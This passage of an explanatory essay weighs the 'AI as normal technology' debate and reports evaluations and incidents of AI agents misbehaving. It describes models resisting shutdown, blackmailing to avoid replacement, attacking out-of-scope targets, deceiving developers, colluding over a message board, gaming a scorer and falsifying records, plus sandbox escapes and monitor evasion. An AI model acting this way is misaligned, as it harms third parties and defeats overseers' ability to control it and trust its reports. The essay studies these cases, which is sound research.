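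But the growthers had case counts, which anybody could plot. Narayanan asked Cotra for a similar continuous measure of danger that people can observe in the real world. Without one, he said, the argument for costly precautions has the same structure as an argument for preparing in case aliens land tomorrow.

He offered this as one of three reasons to expect enough warning. He also thinks that progress is continuous by default, and that well-designed research can help make it so. The remark about aliens shows that policy would be very difficult if dangers appeared suddenly, but it is not evidence that they will appear gradually.

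### Looking for a case count

Cotra's first suggestion was to watch how well AI systems transfer skills from games, code and simulated tasks, where they can practise easily, to messier work. She imagined a system that plays video games ten million times and then needs only 10,000 real examples, instead of ten million, to become a lawyer or a machine-learning engineer. She worries most about skills such as surviving in the wild, making money and avoiding being shut down. If an agent could acquire these without practising them in public, people would have little chance to see it fail at them first.

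Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view that the outside world limits the speed of AI development. Transfer is difficult to measure because outsiders do not know what a model has trained on, so they cannot tell whether it has transferred a skill or practised that skill in training. Narayanan mentioned an experiment in which a model learns an unfamiliar language from a phrasebook, but Cotra found it unsatisfying because the model did not become fluent. They agreed that human-level fluency would be the result to look for.

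Cotra then described a scenario in which an observer with full access to an AI company sees it begin to defer to its AI systems across very broad areas. Soon the systems are working at the level of team leaders, deciding what to buy and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. It is the clearest signal that both accepted. It also fits Cotra's particular fear that companies will devote AI almost entirely to speeding up their own research, and put so little effort into products that the public hardly notices.

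Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude leads comes close to meeting this signal, but it does not cover budgets or purchasing. It shows that a company can publish a running measure of how much it defers to AI, and an outside auditor could check that measure.

The pair also discussed whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Narayanan said that if the balance in cybersecurity shifted towards attackers as AI improved, it would convince him that there is some level of capability at which society should consider slowing AI down. To measure this, he wanted to revive the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA until 2016, in which automated systems had seconds to defend themselves against other automated systems. In 2025 he saw no sign of such a shift in any field. By September 2026 he and Kapoor were calling autonomous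 cyberattacks an urgent risk, but more attacks do not by themselves show that attackers are gaining faster than defenders.

Critics often cite laboratory demonstrations that a model can copy out its own weights. Narayanan discounts this evidence in advance because he already takes that ability for granted when he thinks about safety. He told Cotra that we should assume every model can escape and copy itself. This is partly caution, but he also thinks that if safeguards depend on escape being difficult, any failure will be sudden and will come before society has built up what he calls an "immune system" by dealing with weaker models.

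Cotra pointed out that Narayanan's approach assumes that defenders will keep up and that there will be a clear warning if they do not. Narayanan agreed that he was assuming both. He added that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had not done enough of the right measurement. He may well be right, but this makes his belief in early warnings hard to refute, since he can blame any missed warning on inadequate measurement.

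### What the two camps agreed in November 2025

The two camps then tried to settle some of this in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points on which they agreed. Its co-authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027*, and Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

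The statement grew out of a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini spent two days there looking for near-term questions on which the camps strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a CSET report on a workshop held that month, helps to explain why such questions are so hard to find. Some observers take the growing use of AI in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others look at the same facts and see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

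The most important agreement concerns strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), which the statement defines as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if developers build and deploy it within the decade, their view will have failed or will no longer be useful. *AI 2027* broadly accepts that AI is a normal technology until that happens. The table combines the agreements with the signals from Cotra's conversation.

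| Observation | Normal-technology authors | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI in use by about 2035 | Their view has failed or is no longer useful | More likely than not |
| AI matches or beats experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Possible, but weak evidence about real jobs | Possible, and some benchmarks show how close automated AI research is |
| AI still unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Not very surprising | Not very surprising |
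| AI companies defer to AI across broad areas | Narayanan would substantially change his views | Cotra would see it as the world she fears |
| AI helps cyberattackers more than defenders | Narayanan would consider applying the brakes | Cotra is already unsure that defenders will keep up |

The rows on benchmarks and flights are useful mainly because they rule out two bad arguments: that a model reaching the top of another leaderboard proves the critics right, and that an agent getting lost on an airline's website proves the sceptics right. Kapoor and colleagues expect that an agent that fails to book the flight may falsely report that it has booked it. This would clearly be misbehaviour, but both camps expect it, so it would not favour either.

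Strong AGI would clearly show who was right, but it would be a poor warning, because if the critics are right about control, agents may already be beyond human control by the time everyone agrees that strong AGI has arrived. The *AI 2027* authors say in a footnote that AI may stop being a normal technology somewhat earlier, particularly if it spends a long time matching the best humans at many jobs but not yet at nearly all of them. The two camps said they were working together on measures that would distinguish the two futures in advance.

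### Who thinks it has already happened

By the terms of the joint statement, Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, did not think in November 2025 that AI had stopped being a normal technology. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively. They expected other forms of control to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman, but AI was not yet superhuman. Paul Christiano likewise treated the Hugging Face attack as an early sign of loss of control rather than the loss itself, likening it to an attempted takeover that lacked some crucial elements.

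*AI is Not Normal Technology* goes further and treats parts of the normal-technology view as already refuted. But its evidence on forecasting and persuasion is about what AI can do, not whether AI agents have escaped ordinary governance.

Alexander and his colleagues treat some events as already sufficient evidence against a narrower claim. The normal-technology essay argued that an AI system would have to prove itself in less important settings before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions, and that a system that took instructions too literally would fail those earlier tests. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI updated Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, and told it to avoid political correctness. Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and described violent sexual acts. xAI took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

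The critics also argue that workers can adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, so the boldest users set the pace of adoption rather than the most cautious institutions. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at formal tools, such as hospital software for predicting sepsis, and found decades of delay.

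This is good evidence that institutions can lose control over who uses AI and when, but weaker evidence about agents. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can ignore the answer and remains liable for the patient. Surveys of use would be more relevant to escape if they recorded whether people had given AI systems passwords, money or permission to act without approval. The Grok episode is stronger evidence because a company released a system without catching an obvious fault and faced few consequences. Even so, the company could switch Grok off at any time, and it did so.

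### What would make the critics less worried

Cotra gave the plainest answer. She imagines a spectrum of ways developers might create very capable AI. At one end, somebody invents a single brilliant algorithm in a basement. At the other, developers must gather billions of examples for every job they want AI to do. She would like the world to be close to the data-heavy end, because the main harms would then appear in small forms first and people would have many chances to respond. She would therefore be reassured if AI persistently failed to transfer skills from simulations to real work, for much the same reason that this would vindicate Narayanan.

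She also wants ways to tell which world we are in. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in October 2025, she called for better early warning systems and for rules that make AI companies more transparent. Narayanan had told her that he strongly supports such transparency rules, and that they restrict companies' freedom much less than a ban on releasing open models would. The joint statement endorses transparency requirements and independent audits.

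*AI 2027* sets a stricter condition. It says that handing important decisions to AI systems may make sense once somebody has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned, adequately controlled, or both, and that we are nowhere near that level of assurance. This wording gives control more credit than the paper's general position does, since it allows that good enough control might be enough without alignment. But it doesn't describe what a rigorous demonstration would look like, and such a description is hardest to give if agents might be hiding something.

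### When good behaviour proves little

An intelligence agency does not conclude that an employee is loyal just because he has never been caught passing on secrets, since a competent spy would have the same record. The critics' comparison with espionage implies a similar problem for AI. An agent with aims that its developer would want to remove has a reason to behave well during tests, because bad behaviour would lead the developer to retrain it or switch it off. If the agent understands this and can keep up the act, it is about as likely to behave well during tests as an agent with nothing to hide.

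Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an overseer thinks there is a 60% chance that an agent is harmless, a 30% chance that it has bad aims and hides them badly, and a 10% chance that it has bad aims and hides them well. In any one test, a harmless agent has a 99% chance of behaving well, an agent that hides bad aims badly has a 40% chance, and one that hides them well has a 95% chance. If the agent behaves well in ten independent tests, the overseer can almost rule out that it is hiding bad aims badly, and the probability that it is harmless rises to about 90%. But the probability that it is hiding bad aims well is still about 10%.

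The same numbers produce the asymmetry that critics claim. The good liar is five times as likely to lapse as the harmless agent (5% against 1%), so a single lapse ought to worry the overseer a good deal. A single pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.96 (0.95 divided by 0.99), so it barely changes the odds that the agent is a good liar.

The asymmetry has a limit. Anyone who would worry more after a lapse must worry at least slightly less after a pass, so a critic who treats bad behaviour as proof of misalignment and good behaviour as proof of concealment is making a mistake in probability. In the example, the overall chance that the agent has bad aims fell from 40% to 10%.

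Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this argument. They agreed in the joint statement that AI systems will remain misaligned on the current trajectory, often in ways that evaluations do not detect, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They take this as a reason to rely on control. The argument is also a problem for the critics' own remedy, because if good behaviour cannot show that an agent is aligned, developers who align one will have trouble proving it. Both camps support research that might help, including mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is doing from its internal workings instead of its behaviour.

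Parts of the critics' view can be tested even if AI agents learn to conceal their aims. Agents have to become good at lying before they can hide their aims well, and weaker ones should get caught. If researchers had looked hard for deception and sabotage in those weaker models and found none, that would have counted against the critics. Evidence could also show that the critics are wrong about dates, about whether AI systems collude, or about how well skills transfer.

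Almost no result would count against the critics' claim about superhuman agents. When an agent behaves well, a critic can say either that it is not yet capable enough to be dangerous or that it is already capable enough to hide its aims. Either explanation may be reasonable, but a critic who uses whichever fits the result has not made a prediction that could fail. To make one, critics would need to say beforehand whether they think a particular model can conceal its aims from its overseers, and which tests they would expect to expose it if it tried.

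## Laboratory demonstrations of shutdown resistance and self-exfiltration

Much of the early evidence that AI agents might resist human control came from contrived evaluations. Researchers can repeat an artificial situation hundreds of times, change one detail and see whether the behaviour changes. But they also write the instructions and the story, so a model that avoids a shutdown may be responding to something they unintentionally included. Most of the argument about these experiments is about whether this happened.

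### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, ran the best-known shutdown experiment in 2025. It gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and a command that fetched the next one. Partway through, it warned each model that the next use of the command would run a script that switched the model off. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, which some did by overwriting the script.

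Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When Palisade told the models to allow themselves to be shut down, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade told Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task, the model still resisted in 67% of runs. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". All three models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

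Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the prompt left unclear which instruction took priority. It asked the models to answer every problem, which they could not do if they allowed a shutdown. In the researchers' version of the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs when instructed in advance to allow a shutdown. When the researchers added that this instruction outranked all others and that the way to comply was to keep asking for the next problem, Gemini complied every time. It still did so when told that a newer model would replace it, and o3 and o4-mini gave the same results.

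The DeepMind team also kept the original wording but moved the shutdown to after the models had submitted their answers. All three models then complied in every run. A model with a drive to survive would have had as much reason to resist after submitting its answers as before.

Palisade had not claimed to find a survival instinct. One of its researchers agreed that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to finish the task. The researcher added that showing a behaviour exists is useful but does not explain what motivates a model or how training shaped those motives.

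Many critics of the normal-technology view find a drive to finish the task worrying enough. They usually argue from instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on helps an agent achieve almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad, a philosopher, replies that an agent may have several goals. Staying on might help it finish the maths but conflict with another goal, such as respecting what people want, and the argument does not show which goal the agent would act on. Palisade's extra instruction in effect gave the models a second goal of this kind. o3 and GPT-5 followed it far more often than not, but Grok 4 usually didn't.

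Thorstad gives other reasons to draw only limited conclusions from these results. They come from a single task in a single study, and nothing harmful would have followed if a model had stayed on. He also argues that one model out of thirteen accounts for most of the resistance, but this is true only of the runs in which Palisade told the models to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, which few operators would think to include in a prompt about arithmetic, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4.

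If ambiguity explains most of the behaviour, that is mildly good news for ordinary governance. A company can clarify its instructions, and it can also put the off switch where the agent cannot reach it. But operators cannot foresee every ambiguity in their instructions, and an agent that misunderstands them may still disable its off switch.

### Blackmail under threat of replacement

In the best-known scenario in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave its model Claude access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut Claude down at five o'clock and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

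Anthropic ran related scenarios on models from other developers. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces parts of Anthropic's report. There, Anthropic wrote that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do harm, including blackmail, corporate espionage and, in extreme scenarios, actions that could lead to someone's death. These models also date from 2025 or earlier.

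Anthropic attributed the behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion. It also ran a version in which the model had no explicit goal and its replacement would have the same aims, leaving replacement itself as the only threat. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Unlike in the DeepMind re-test, removing the conflict between goals did not remove the behaviour. But Anthropic could not say how much of it came from a desire to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up.

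Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise this whole line of research in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe famously signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded his sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted his signs. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim, who also tended to sign almost at random until somebody fed or tickled him.

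Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in research on AI, where anecdotes spread more widely than the details behind them. People often repeat that GPT-4 hired an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would do it. But a researcher had suggested the hiring site, and also operated the browser because GPT-4 could not.

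They object that Anthropic built the blackmail experiment's scenario in a way that encouraged blackmail. Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary materials that the story ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in a less contrived setting. For the shutdown experiments, they suggest a control with a harmless story, in which a model has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers between desserts much as it wavers between finishing a task and shutting down, the shutdown experiments have measured how models handle contradictory instructions, and their results sound sinister only because of the story.

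The dessert control would be a good check on the shutdown results, and the DeepMind re-test made a similar check by removing the contradiction. The objection is weaker against the blackmail result, because a model with no acceptable way to reach its goal can still leave the goal unmet, as a decent employee in the same position would. Summerfield and colleagues also compare models to actors, who can play gangsters without being violent themselves. That comparison is weaker when a model has tools, because an agent that plays a blackmailer and has a working email account sends somebody a real threat.

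Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it knew of no cases of this kind in real deployments of its own or other companies' models. It thereby partly conceded the point about how often such behaviour occurs, but an experiment can show that a behaviour is possible without showing that it is common.

### The ability to copy itself out

To escape its developer by copying itself, an agent would have to obtain its own weights, move them past the developer's defences, find a computer powerful enough to run them and keep that computer running. Researchers can test these skills separately, without letting a model carry out the whole sequence. In spring 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests designed to detect these abilities as they emerge.

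In December 2025, AISI published a report on two years of testing. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, AISI found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. On that evidence, models up to 2025 had some of the skills needed to escape but did not use them on their own.

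AISI has since tested related skills. In March 2026 it introduced a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which researchers run untrusted software. The following month it reported that it had placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

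A much harder test followed in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI asked models to gain administrative control of the section holding the company's research. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

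The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a router fault made protected services easier to reach than AISI had intended. An AI company's network, with people guarding it, could be much harder to break into, and the models would still have to get the weights out and run them somewhere.

AISI told the models to break in, so Zero Energy is evidence only about ability. Narayanan already assumes that models can escape, so the result should not surprise him. It does bear on the continuity hypothesis. One generation of OpenAI's models failed every time and the next succeeded every time, which suggests that the clumsy stage can be short. But a pass-or-fail score exaggerates such jumps, since GPT-5.6 Sol may have completed much of the attack before it failed.

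### Attacks that nobody requested

AISI has also looked for attacks that models begin without being asked. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September. They gave it difficult security exercises that each listed the systems it was allowed to attack. In each exercise, earlier attempts had failed, and somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the network, the internet and the people on it, so the attacks could not harm anyone.

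The researchers looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target uses. GPT-6 Astra carried out such an attack on an outside project in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-6 Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive the project's developers, or used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

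AISI had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity before it starts. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have stopped much of what they saw. The figures therefore describe the model's behaviour without its usual safeguards, and customers using the protected version would probably see far fewer attacks.

The design meets several objections that Summerfield and colleagues, at the same institute, had raised the year before. Souly and colleagues ran each of 100 scenarios five times, compared three models and varied one instruction. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misconduct in early testing, GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", the model did so in 4 of 49 runs.

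As in the shutdown experiments, a clearer instruction removed most of the behaviour. But the original wording was standard for such exercises, and 8% is still a high rate of attacks on strangers who had been explicitly declared off limits.

In those ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. It could receive only an automatic message to proceed using its best judgement, of the kind many agent evaluations use when no person is available to answer. In 44% of runs it treated this message as approval, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 attacked less often but never asked for permission, so an agent's asking does not show that it will wait for a proper answer.

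One of the earlier objections still applies, because AISI had a model write the scenarios and its instructions included guidance on what was likely to elicit the behaviour. The researchers checked that the prompts did not encourage an attack, but the 29.2% rate still comes from situations they designed to be tempting. The rate might have been higher in longer runs, because models sometimes ran out of time while stuck on an early step, such as creating a false identity.

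In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack on a real software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what would make the model stop. They recreated the moment of the attempt in simulation and let the model continue. They also edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

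After about four edits, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet when it resumed the task, it still attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly forbidding attacks, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Operators would normally put such a rule in their main instructions, which a model might follow more reliably than a summary.

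Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear in three models. Ambiguity alone does not easily explain the gap, because the models could give the right answer and then act against it. An operator who asks an agent what it would consider harmful may therefore learn little about what it will do ten hours into a difficult job.

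The models' written reasoning helps to explain the gap. Between 11% and 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model, included any explicit thought about harm. Mythos 5 often concluded, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They worry that it will mislead monitors that read a model's reasoning, because an attack looks acceptable if everyone involved is simulated.

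### When a model suspects a test

Models sometimes correctly suspect that a situation is artificial, which can bias results in either direction. A model that thinks its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual. If it thinks the people around it are simulated, it may behave worse, because no real person would be hurt.

AISI found signs that awareness of a test can make a model either less or more likely to attack. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the simulated continuation of the July incident, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often recognised that it might be in an alignment test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of that experiment because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. Souly and colleagues think that awareness of the simulation may have caused some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks in September.

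They had worked hard to make the September simulation convincing. The language model that ran it had tools for details it tended to get wrong, and it could correct mistakes that GPT-6 Astra noticed. GPT-6 Astra still caught real faults, including a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA. It also reported faults that did not exist, in one case because it had miscounted the characters in a file's fingerprint. A model's suspicion therefore does not always mean that the simulation was poor.

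The older shutdown results have the same problem. In 89% of the DeepMind runs where the prompt told Gemini to allow a shutdown and it did not comply at once, its reasoning included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge. Gemini may have treated the notice as a puzzle to solve, which was not the intent.

Summerfield and colleagues doubted in 2025 that "evaluation awareness" was the right term. The evidence they discussed showed that models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. They compared this to image-recognition software that can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones but cannot detect whether its own computer is indoors. The 2026 evidence is harder to dismiss this way, because models now raise the possibility during a task that they are being tested themselves, and they generally refrain from attacking when they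 suspect that the test is about alignment. Researchers can measure that effect without deciding whether the models are aware in any deeper sense.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise against ignoring misconduct by a model that had correctly said it was in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said the same thing in July about real people, and some models say it in ordinary use. They are right, since an agent that sometimes mistakes the world for a test could do real damage while believing that it was harming nobody. But their argument does not establish how often agents make that mistake, and we cannot infer this from the rate in a simulation.

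Good results need similar caution. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, six days after releasing it. The company now says that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should consider the lack of observed failures alongside evidence that the model recognizes when it is being tested.

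### From a test rate to ordinary use

AISI's and OpenAI's tests rank the same two models in opposite orders. In AISI's September simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that in its own alignment evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was the less likely of the two to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results may be correct, since a model can follow most restrictions more reliably than its predecessor and still be worse in one kind of situation. Neither result is therefore enough to describe the model's behaviour in general.

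How often a model is found to break rules also depends on what the researchers count. In July 2026 AISI published results on cheating in its cyber evaluations, where models must find a hidden string of text without breaking the rules of the exercise. The Decoder reported that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4%, but it never completed a supply-chain attack in the September simulation.

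We can't use any of these rates to forecast behavior in ordinary use without knowing how often agents meet similar situations at work. Suppose GPT-6 Astra, without its classifiers, also attacked in 29.2% of such situations outside the laboratory. If one task in 100,000 were like AISI's scenarios, it would attack about three times in every million tasks. If one in 1,000 were, it would attack about 290 times. We can't tell from the simulation which of these invented frequencies is closer to the truth, because AISI chose the scenarios rather than sampling them from real work.

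Controlled tests are much better than investigations of real incidents at showing what triggers a behaviour. The DeepMind team could move the shutdown to the end of the task and see what difference it made, and Souly and colleagues could do the same by adding one line about scope. Investigators of a real incident have only one version of events, unless they rebuild it in simulation as Järviniemi and colleagues did. Developers can use such test results straight away, for example by writing clearer limits into an agent's standard instructions and by not letting an automatic reply count as consent.

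These experiments largely cannot test the institutional claim. In the September simulation, a language model played the developers who might have rejected the malicious code. Switching off the classifiers was reasonable for measuring what the model was inclined to do, but those runs cannot show how many attacks the classifiers would have missed. Researchers can test some safeguards in the laboratory. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could evade the monitors that read its reasoning, largely in tests where OpenAI had instructed it to. It is much harder to stage a company's decision to withdraw a profitable product, or a regulator's decision to force the withdrawal.

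In July 2026, AISI gave agents live internet access in some of its evaluations. It found that in 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test, some of them against real people.

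## Incidents in which developers' own agents reached outside systems

In several events in 2026, including AISI's live-internet runs, agents acted on real systems during a test or training run. In the largest, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skill.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, who had debated Narayanan in 2025, work at METR, which measures what AI agents can do. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

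OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on the investigation's scope in advance, and OpenAI could redact anything not yet public. The investigators say that, beyond the cuts they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators relied for most of the analysis on agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. They caught some of the model's mistakes, expect that they missed others, and could not rule out that it had misled them. A commenter on the investigation's LessWrong page blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash.

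### A test with impossible questions

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other method would fail.

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible because the weakness does not allow an attack. OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

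On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with budgets that let them work for days. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. This split alone does not show that the research model was more likely to attack, because OpenAI may have launched more agents on it.

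OpenAI had switched off or left out several safeguards that its customers' agents have, including classifiers that block dangerous hacking, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. Testing an agent's ability is a good reason to switch off the classifiers, but not to go without monitoring, because a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and alerts a person doesn't affect the measurement. OpenAI had concentrated such monitoring on its internal coding agents rather than on research runs like these.

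The agents had no direct internet access and no approved way to contact each other. But they could reach a shared, internet-connected service that supplied them with software packages.

### Two months of warnings

The trouble with the package service had started by 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note there asking other agents for a file it could not get: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board.

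| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Used the package service to reach the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and the message board at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service and scanned the research network | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
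| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the compromise, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI's next reported alert came 11 days later |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked the agents out |
| 19–20 July | Took control of a cluster of OpenAI's own computers | OpenAI stopped the tests and connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

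The hardest decision to defend came on 27 June, when the staff on call advised that an ExploitGym run did not need to stop. They had already traced the suspicious activity to the run and knew that its agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route through the network. A week later the agents' activity brought the service down, and a second group of responders found that somebody had administrator access to it. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

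They responded by taking the service offline, removing the password that all the agents had shared, blocking the known routes and telling the software's vendor about the flaw. Agents reached the internet again by another route less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

Rebuilding the service erased the old message board, but not what the research model had learned in training while the board existed. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly flat, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply.

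### What the agents were after

The July message board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded, correctly as far as the investigators could tell, that its task was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents also organised themselves. When the first agent was running out of budget, it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which then sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the rest. They sometimes did this under pressure from agents whose job was to recruit volunteers.

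Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task from public information. They could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They therefore spent days looking for a way to fool the check, and attacked Hugging Face partly to try to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. None of this improved the agents' scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

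Accounts of the motive differ slightly. In its later timeline, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face concludes that the agent was trying to cheat and thought Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues think understanding the scorer mattered more. They looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. An AI model did this sorting and the investigators did not check it closely, so the exact numbers are uncertain. In both accounts, the agents' aims were limited to the test they were taking.

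The agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but this made little difference to whether they took part. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some time when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. One agent refused because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using credentials it had no right to, but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and first asked the other agents for consent, but the idea was dropped because of ethical objections.

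The agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' data showed clear interest in doing so. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent succeeded in making the record show an action or result different from the real one. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, never a person. OpenAI adds that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless those logs are different from the one the investigators read.

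### The break-in and its discovery

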